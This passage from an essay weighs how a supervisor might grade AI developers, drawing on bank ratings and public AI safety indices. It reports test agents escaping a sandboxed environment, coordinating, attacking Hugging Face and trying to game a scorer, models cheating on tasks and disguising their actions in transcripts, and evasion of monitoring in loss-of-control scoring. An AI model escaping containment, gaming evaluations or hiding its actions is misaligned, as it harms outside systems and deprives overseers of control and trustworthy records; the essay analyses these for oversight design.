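SaferAI sets the weights within each dimension according to its own view of what matters. An extract from its 2025 ratings, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute (2025), shows how the weights multiply. Risk identification counts for 25 per cent of the overall score, the classification of known risks for 40 per cent of risk identification, and good coverage of the risks in the research literature for 50 per cent of classification. Coverage of the literature therefore counts for 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5 per cent of the overall score. The method a company's own staff use to search for unknown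 risks counts for about 2.5 per cent.

For a few criteria, SaferAI takes the higher of two scores instead of an average. It does this where a company can reach the same goal in two ways, such as testing its models rigorously itself or having outsiders do it. This is the reverse of a worst-component rule, and it makes sense when either approach would be enough.

Two researchers did the first scoring, one of them covering governance and the other the remaining three dimensions. Two more checked the results for consistency. The five highest scores were:

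| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 11% |
| **Overall** | **34%** | **33%** | **24%** | **21%** | **20%** |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, but if each company is scored by its weakest component, OpenAI leads with 28 per cent to Anthropic's 21. Anthropic's framework is less even than OpenAI's, being strong on governance but weak on defining acceptable risk. The one-point lead means very little because the order depends on the scoring rule.

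The median company scored 18 per cent. A framework that combined the industry's best provisions would have scored 51 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other.

SaferAI discloses that it helped G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, to write the framework that came third. It also publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it favoured G42. Readers of the AI Safety Index cannot check an individual reviewer in this way. The scores above are somewhat dated because they cover Anthropic's framework from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

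### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford and several other universities score developers on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), has 100 indicators in three domains: 34 for "upstream" resources such as training data and computing power, 30 for the model itself, and 36 for "downstream" use and its effects. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

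The formula sets no explicit weights, so a subject's weight depends on how many indicators it has. Data acquisition has 12 and accountability has three, so how a company obtains its data counts four times as much as its oversight and whistleblower protection. If the researchers split one indicator into two, whatever it measured would count double.

The 13 companies averaged about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Companies that prepared their own disclosure reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into taking part.

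AI developers' average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 17 points lower than in 2024. Some of the fall reflects a stricter test, because the researchers had replaced many indicators and made several harder to satisfy. Bank supervisors have the same problem when they compare composite CAMELS ratings from before and after a revision.

In the index, Anthropic satisfies every indicator that OpenAI does except two, on rewards for reporting flaws in AI systems and on data retention, and it satisfies others that OpenAI does not. Anthropic is therefore the more transparent company unless those two indicators carry enormous weight. This comparison does not directly measure safety, because a company can be open about inadequate precautions.

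### Why the rankings disagree

The Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, 2.01 to 1.32, but SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, particularly on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind does better in indices that also count research and the reports companies publish about each model. SaferAI says the ratings measure different things and complement each other.

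This is a fair defence of the ratings but a weak defence of the overall score. If Meta writes a clearer framework and Google DeepMind does more safety research, a reader learns more from those two facts than from either ranking.

The raters themselves report most of the known criticisms, which mainly concern the evidence rather than the averaging. One reviewer for the AI Safety Index called its current harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", because benchmarks don't capture harms such as self-harm encouraged by chatbots. The institute agreed, and it advises readers to treat benchmark results as a minimum and plans to widen the domain.

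The institute also concedes that it can't verify what companies report. It has no indicator for spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. A bank examiner could ask to see the records. SaferAI has a similar limit. It checks whether a framework includes a commitment, not whether the commitment is well designed or kept. Its researchers argue that a framework exists to make a company accountable, so a company with good practices and a vague framework deserves its low score.

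The press tends to lead with the overall grade, as in eWeek's headline *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The headline is accurate but omits the domain grades, which for Anthropic range from D+ to B+.

### Developers' own thresholds

The leading developers also assess their own models, and mostly assess each risk separately. A typical framework sets a capability threshold for each kind of danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to put certain safeguards in place. If the company can't do so, Stelling and colleagues think the framework should commit it to stop developing or releasing the model until it can.

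OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, which rates cybersecurity and other risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). On 7 August 2026, while testing its new model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. It confirmed that rating on 1 September after further tests.

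According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. The cybersecurity finding alone triggered that requirement. A harmless result on biology would not have cancelled it, because OpenAI didn't average Astra's results across risks.

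Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September 2026, also gives separate results. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, a threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It rates misalignment risk, the danger that the model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, as "low". The first two results are yes-or-no answers about what the model can do, and the third is a judgment in words about how likely it is to cause harm, so averaging the three would be meaningless.

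Unlike a 5 for capital, which means that a bank is in trouble, a Critical for cybersecurity means that the model is powerful. The company that reports it may be managing the risk well or badly. A capability threshold resembles the Canadian supervisor's Tier rating, which isn't a mark against the institution either.

The companies also write the thresholds and decide for themselves whether a model has reached them. Stelling and colleagues illustrate the risk with xAI, whose draft framework had specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, released the following month, no longer contained the thresholds. No outside body could make xAI keep them, though the timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

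Even where companies set thresholds, they often word them loosely. Every company in SaferAI's study scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. It was often unclear who made the final decision. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index asked Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group. They found no procedure at xAI that connected a breached threshold to a decision about release.

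### Rating a model and rating the company that builds it

A model rating describes one system at one time. A hospital or a bank can use it to judge whether that system resists misuse, but the rating becomes obsolete when the developer replaces the system. A company rating describes an organisation that will build further models, so it has to cover matters such as who can stop a release, whether staff can report concerns, and how the company treats models it uses only internally.

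Some schemes rate only the technology. RiskRubric, a scheme from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, evaluates AI models, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and the servers that connect models to outside tools. A good RiskRubric result doesn't show that the developer would act responsibly with a more dangerous model.

The AI Safety Index uses facts about models to grade companies. Its current harms domain includes the benchmark results of each company's leading model, and its risk assessment domain covers the tests run on current models. eWeek warns that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs, and says the index is more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products.

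A grade that mixes evidence about a model with evidence about its developer can be misleading. Suppose a developer releases a model that scores well on safety benchmarks and in the same month dismisses the team that tested it. The developer's current harms grade would rise because of work by people who have left. CAMELS reduces this problem by grading Management separately from Earnings.

SaferAI used to mix the levels too. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on every public document, including reports on individual models. It then rated only frameworks, partly because model reports vary in depth even within one company. Its researchers also thought a report shows only what a company did once, whereas a framework is a formal commitment. The narrower rating is easier to compare across companies, but it doesn't measure whether they follow their frameworks.

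New models can also quickly make a company rating out of date. The summer 2026 index used evidence up to 3 June, and OpenAI designated Astra as Critical three months later. The index therefore can't reflect how OpenAI handled the most dangerous model it had identified up to then.

### What official schemes ask for

Governments have begun to require safety frameworks and audits. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. A developer using the template identifies and analyses its risks, and estimates when its models might reach higher risk tiers. It then decides for itself whether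 each risk is acceptable, and the process ends there without producing a grade for the company.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law could also reward vagueness, since a company that promises little has few commitments it could break. SaferAI's ratings discourage vagueness by giving vague promises low scores.

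Illinois's SB 315 goes further by introducing audits from 2028. An audit compares what a company does with a stated standard and reports where the two differ. These reports are closer to a bank examiner's findings than to a rating, and the bill does not turn them into a grade.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, has proposed a scale of assurance levels, from 1 to 4, for how thorough an audit is. The levels range from a limited check over a fixed period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They could easily be mistaken for grades, but a developer could do badly in an audit at the highest level. Readers can use the level to judge how far to trust the auditors' conclusions. Neither CAMELS nor the public indices show this information alongside their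 grades.

The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of the European Code and the state laws as background, but doesn't require them to grade by it. A grade therefore doesn't show whether the company complies with the law, and none of the official schemes attaches consequences to the grade.

No one appears to have published a proposal for a public supervisor to give AI developers CAMELS-style ratings. The AI Safety Index has a similar form, but its reviewers rely on published material and on answers that companies are not required to give.

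## Which structure would suit AI developers

A supervisor of AI developers would have at least five risks to grade. People could use a developer's models for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. A model could act outside its developer's control, someone could steal it, or it could harm its ordinary users. The argument against putting these risks into one composite rating runs as follows:

1. A composite is sound only if its components bear on a common outcome, as the components of a bank rating bear on bank failure.
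2. The five risks have no common outcome.
3. Strength against one risk does not make up for weakness against another.
4. A supervisor should therefore grade the risks separately and issue no composite.

This argument for separate grades applies to AI developers the conditions that make a composite score sound in other fields, and no published proposal appears to set it out this way. The areas being graded share no common outcome, and strength in one does not offset weakness in another. These are separate reasons, so the conclusion could still hold if one of them turned out to be wrong.

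A composite rating does not always need components that share a common outcome, because it can also express how worried the supervisor is. The FFIEC defines its grades partly in this way. An examiner could say that a developer needs close attention without claiming that biological weapons and harm to users lead to the same result. But such a composite is useful for little beyond deciding how many staff to send, and it has to rest on judgment, because the weights in a formula can only be set by reference to a common outcome.

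### Expected severe harm as the common outcome

Lawmakers already use something like a common outcome. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate developers' own thresholds into expected harm. For each route by which people could misuse a model, they multiply three quantities:

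expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

AI's contribution is the difference between the result with AI and the result without it. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $500,000, for a total of $10 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the total becomes $22.5 million, of which AI accounts for $12.5 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust this figure for how the developer releases the model. Restricting access lowers it, while publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can raise it because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

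The method produced a usable calculation for one of the three risks they tried, cyberattacks, though most of the inputs are their own illustrative estimates. Even their starting point, global cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. For AI systems that automate AI research, they used the rate of AI progress instead of expected harm, since faster progress could worsen several risks without causing one particular kind of damage.

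Model theft and harm to users do not fit the unit well. A stolen model causes harm through how the thief uses it, so adding theft to cyber and biological misuse would count some of the same harm twice. A chatbot that encourages self-harm may injure people one at a time, and a threshold set for single catastrophes can miss all of those cases.

Experts can still compare risks by judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 of them rated the severity of different AI risks on one scale, under business as usual and with pragmatic mitigations. Those ratings concern AI as a whole, but a supervisor would need to know how much a particular developer adds to each risk.

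Cyber misuse, biological misuse and loss of control could each kill many people, so the claim that these risks have no common outcome is too strong. In practice it is close to true, because nobody can yet measure all three well enough to weight them in an overall score.

Better measurement would not justify averaging the grades anyway. Suppose that each step down a four-grade scale means a tenfold higher chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, from 0.01 per cent for a 1 to 10 per cent for a 4. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

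1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)

| Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Average grade | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 10.02% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.30% |

The averages are equal, but one developer is more than 30 times as dangerous as the other. The combined chance can never be lower than the largest single chance, so using a common unit leads to something close to a worst-component rule. This conclusion is an inference from the arithmetic. Anterola and colleagues propose thresholds for models, not grades for companies, and say their calculation does not determine whether a developer should release a model.

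### Where one strength can offset a weakness

A bank's capital absorbs losses on its bad loans. AI developers have no comparable safeguard that works across all their risks. For example, making a model always refuse to help with biological weapons doesn't make it harder to steal.

The AI safety company Gray Swan tests models for separate hazards, and its results fit this pattern. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its tasks least often, at 0.8 per cent, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it processes. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated 62.8 per cent of the time. The two Google results come from different models, so they don't show that one model has both traits, but a rating of Google would have to cover both models.

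Where the risks do interact, they tend to make each other worse. Someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, so poor security can undo good work on preventing misuse.

Within a single risk, though, one protection can often make up for the lack of another. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores a model on harmful motives, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and multiplies the scores because the danger requires all three. A model with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.064, while a model with 0.5 for each gets 0.125, about twice as much, although its average is lower. But a model that is very good at evasion might hide that ability during tests, and its near-zero score for evasion would then bring the overall score close to zero.

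The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating for jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the rating adds four scores, each from 0 to 3. The score for how much an attacker gains sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other three, so a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new can't earn a high rating just by being easy to use.

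Both schemes combine measurements that bear on one danger, and neither grades a developer. They support the approach used in the LFI system, where examiners combine evidence within each component without combining the components themselves.

### What the Hugging Face incident should count for

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents escaped, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents'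 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI had seen warning signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the security team fixed the system the agents had misused, and testing resumed. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

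Under a worst-component rule, a failing grade for containment would fail the whole company. There is a good case for this, because developers rely on containment when they test their most dangerous models, and an escape by a more capable model might be impossible to reverse. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot".

But the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* notes that the damage appears to have been limited. The newsletter also reports that Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, starting in April. Meta reported a similar breach. If any escape meant failure, all three companies would have failed, and the result would not have shown which had the worst controls. Companies would also have less reason to search their records. METR had a related worry that a report might discourage developers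 from inviting outside investigators next time, and admits that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

The LFI distinction between future and present danger could also be used to rate AI developers. A single failure of containment should decide the overall rating, however good the other grades are, until the developer can show that it has regained control. On 19 July the danger was present, because agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and the company was only beginning to understand what was happening. Once a developer has shut down the activity and shown that its new controls work, the grade could rise to a moderate weakness with a deadline for repair. No published report on the incident proposes this rule; it is an inference from the bank system.

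A supervisor would have had reason to be slow with the upgrade. On 28 September OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

The incident also shows how little outside graders can see. When the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment that same month, the warnings of May and June were not yet public.

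### Whether weak governance calls for an overall grade

Poor governance can worsen every risk at once, which is a serious objection to separate grades. OpenAI later estimated that monitoring it already had would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had not run that monitoring on these cyber tests. It also found that the instructions and software controls it uses in ChatGPT, which it had not applied to these tests, could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. A company that makes such decisions badly for cyber tests may also make them badly for biological ones.

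This is a strong argument for including a governance component and giving it special treatment in the decision rule, but a weaker argument for a composite. A poor composite would show that something was wrong but not that governance was the cause, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank's composite rating of 3. And if governance drove all the other risks, the grades would rise and fall together, so the composite would mostly repeat the governance grade.

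A governance component brings back the problem of double counting. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the company's repairs under security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. An examiner could lower the grade under each heading for the same incident. One test for double counting is whether each lower grade records a separate fault that needs its own repair.

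By that test, the incident justifies two lower grades. The missing monitoring was a containment fault, and OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at or above a certain capability during training or evaluation. The failure to act on warnings was a governance fault. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a test, and it now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An out-of-date policy document about the same monitoring would not justify a third lower grade.

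### Four designs applied to three developers

Suppose a supervisor grades the five risks and governance from 1 to 4. A 1 means sound and a 2 means a minor weakness. A 3 is a moderate weakness that would endanger people later if the developer left it alone, and a 4 is a grave weakness that endangers them now. The supervisor needs to decide whether each developer is in good standing, and could do so in four ways:

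- **Judgment composite:** examiners choose an overall grade, and the developer passes with a 1 or a 2.
- **Weighted average:** the developer passes with an average of 2.00 or better, using the weights in the table.
- **Worst-component rule:** the developer passes only if no grade is worse than 2.
- **Tolerant rule:** the developer may have one 3 but no 4, much like the Federal Reserve's current rule for large firms.

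Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented, and their grades are chosen to make the designs disagree.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse (20%) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Biological misuse (20%) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of control (20%) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Theft of models (15%) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Harm to users (10%) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Governance (15%) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Judgment composite** | Fail (3 or 4) | Probably pass (2) | Uncertain (2 or 3) |
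| **Weighted average** | Pass (1.75) | Fail (2.05) | Pass (1.70) |
| **Worst-component rule** | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Tolerant rule** | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The weighted average gives the worst results. It passes Alder, which can't control its models, and fails Birch, whose only notable problem is moderately weak security. Changing the weights would not fix this. A developer with a 4 in one component and a 1 in all the others has an average of 1 + 3*w*, where *w* is the weight of the component graded 4. It fails only if *w* is more than one third. At most two components can have that much weight, so whatever weights the supervisor chose, a developer could have a grave weakness in any one of at least four of the six components and still pass.

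Under the worst-component rule, Alder fails, but so does Birch. If most developers have at least one moderate weakness, nearly all of them will fail, and the supervisor will need another way to tell them apart.

The tolerant rule separates Alder from Birch, but its result for Cedar may depend on where the examiner records a problem. Suppose Cedar got both of its 3s because nobody on duty had the authority to stop a dangerous test. If the examiner records this only under governance and gives loss of control a 2, Cedar passes. An examiner setting a composite could allow for the shared cause and give Cedar a 2, but another might give it a 3 on the same facts. There are no past failures of AI developers to check either rating against.

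Tolerating one weakness also loosens a rule more when there are more components. Six components with four grades each have 4⁶ = 4,096 possible profiles. The worst-component rule passes 2⁶ = 64 of them. The tolerant rule passes another 6 × 2⁵ = 192, for a total of 256, or four times as many. In the LFI system, which has three components, the same change raised the number of passing profiles from 8 to 20, a factor of 2.5.

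A supervisor could tighten the rule by never tolerating a 3 for governance, since governance determines whether a developer will repair anything else. That would leave 224 passing profiles and avoid the legal dispute that Barr raised about large bank groups. The supervisor could also set a deadline for fixing the one tolerated weakness, as Conditionally Meets Expectations does. Both changes are inferences from the banking record, and no published proposal for AI developers contains them.

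### Rules for stopping or releasing a model

Whatever grades a supervisor gives, someone still has to decide whether a developer may release a model. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes one possible rule, from a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

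Any one of the three dangers would be enough, and a good result on the other two would not offset it. The bill therefore combines a common measure of severity with a worst-component rule. The bar is very high, though, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading developers have recently disclosed caused damage on that scale. It also describes the text as an early draft that competes with several others. The Hugging Face incident would probably not have met the test, so a supervisor would need other rules for less extreme cases.

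*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. The scale is based on the categories the US government uses for nuclear hazards and biological laboratories. The framework would also place independent examiners inside the companies, an arrangement based partly on federal oversight of large financial institutions. This is the closest of the published proposals to bank supervision, but its levels describe how dangerous a model is, and the examiners would check whether the safeguards meet the requirements for that level.

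A decision rule could combine a model's hazard level with the developer's grades. The relevant grades would depend on what the developer wanted to do:

| Decision | Most relevant grades | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test a more capable model internally | Loss of control, theft, governance | The public has no access yet |
| Offer the model through the developer's own service | Cyber misuse, biological misuse, harm to users | The developer controls the safeguards between the model and its users |
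| Publish the model's weights | Cyber and biological misuse, assessed without safeguards | Users can remove the safeguards, and theft no longer matters |

This table is also an inference, not a published scheme. It gives another reason to keep the grades separate, because a single composite would apply the same weights to all three decisions.

Readers who can see the separate grades will average them, and the public indices already provide overall scores. A supervisor can't stop readers from averaging by withholding its own overall score, but it can refuse to act on the average and publish the rule it uses to make decisions, much as Ofsted's legal categories are public.

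### A handful of developers

Bank supervisors use composite ratings partly to follow trends across thousands of institutions. AI supervisors would have little need for this, because they would have few developers to rate. The Future of Life Institute grades nine, and the framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover only developers that build very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

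Among nine developers, one downgrade raises the share with an unsatisfactory rating by 11 percentage points. Among the roughly 36 firms in the LFI system, it raises the share by about 3 points, and among 6,000 banks by less than 0.02. A trend line for nine companies would mostly show individual rating changes, and readers could often guess which company had caused each jump. Nine companies are also too few for the kind of statistical check that Correia and colleagues ran on about 550 failed banks.

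The LFI group is therefore the closer comparison. The Federal Reserve can read about 36 profiles without a composite to sort them, and nine profiles would be easier. The comparison is weakest on evidence, because examiners of a large bank group can check capital and liquidity grades against figures, while an AI supervisor would have nothing as well tested for most of the components it grades.

With so few firms, the more useful pattern to look for is a weakness that several share. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis to deal with risks that build up across AI developers together. It proposes a reporting system and safety buffers rather than ratings, but separate grades would suit that purpose. Within a few weeks in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had attacked real systems during tests. Low containment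 grades for all three would have made the shared problem obvious, whereas middling overall scores could have had unrelated causes.

### When examiners are unable to assess a risk

Sometimes the accurate grade would be "unable to assess". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that several developers' tests can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. Such a result doesn't show that the risk is high, so an examiner forced to choose between a 2 and a 4 would have to give a more precise grade than the tests support.

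Access is another limit. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine, and its planned repairs were outside their scope. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their own actions, so even complete records may not be accurate.

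For a thorough inquiry, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A supervisor with legal powers could demand all of this, and could then distinguish a developer that refuses access from one that cooperates but faces a question researchers can't yet answer.

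The two cases call for different consequences. A supervisor could treat refusal of access as a grave weakness until the developer cooperates, because developers would otherwise have a reason to hide their worst area. If the science is the obstacle, the supervisor could require the safeguards that a higher risk would call for. OpenAI applied such safeguards when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level. For each "unable to assess" grade, the supervisor would state the reason and the evidence that would resolve it. The published proposals above don't include such a grade, so its design here is an inference.

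A weighted average handles missing grades poorly. If examiners could not assess Alder's loss-of-control risk and averaged the other five components, Alder's score would improve from 1.75 to 1.19.

### Gaming and ageing

Developers could game any of these designs, for example by improving whichever grade is easiest to raise if grades are averaged, or by leaving one moderate weakness unfixed under the tolerant rule. Rated firms also lobby for rules that suit them. The Bank Policy Institute and American Bankers Association (2025) urged the Federal Reserve to adopt its more lenient LFI test "without delay".

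AI developers have an extra advantage because they largely decide what counts as evidence. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) notes that they choose what "safe" means, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations. She proposes a public list of such choices, so that the office could see what each developer had decided without dictating the answer. Examiners could use the list to spot a developer that stops testing as soon as it gets a reassuring result.

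The models can also try to game the tests. During the Hugging Face incident, many agents kept attacking to satisfy a check they believed the scorer would apply, though OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it. A good test result is weaker evidence about a model that reasons this way, so examiners would need to look at how the model got it.

New models make ratings go out of date quickly. Zvi's *AI #195*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, lists recent releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out within weeks of OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1. Silicon Valley Bank's last ratings took more than 11 months to produce, and an AI developer could replace its main model several times in that period.

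The meaning of a grade can also change over time. The Frontier Model Forum measures a jailbreak against what attackers can already do with other tools, so a 0 in 2026 probably won't mean the same as a 0 in 2028. A supervisor would have to date each grade and record the standard behind it.

A fixed annual examination would suit governance better than the risk of cyber misuse, which can change with a single release. With separate grades, examiners could reassess cyber misuse for each major model and leave the governance grade in place until they had new evidence. With an overall score, they would have to revise the score every time a component changed.
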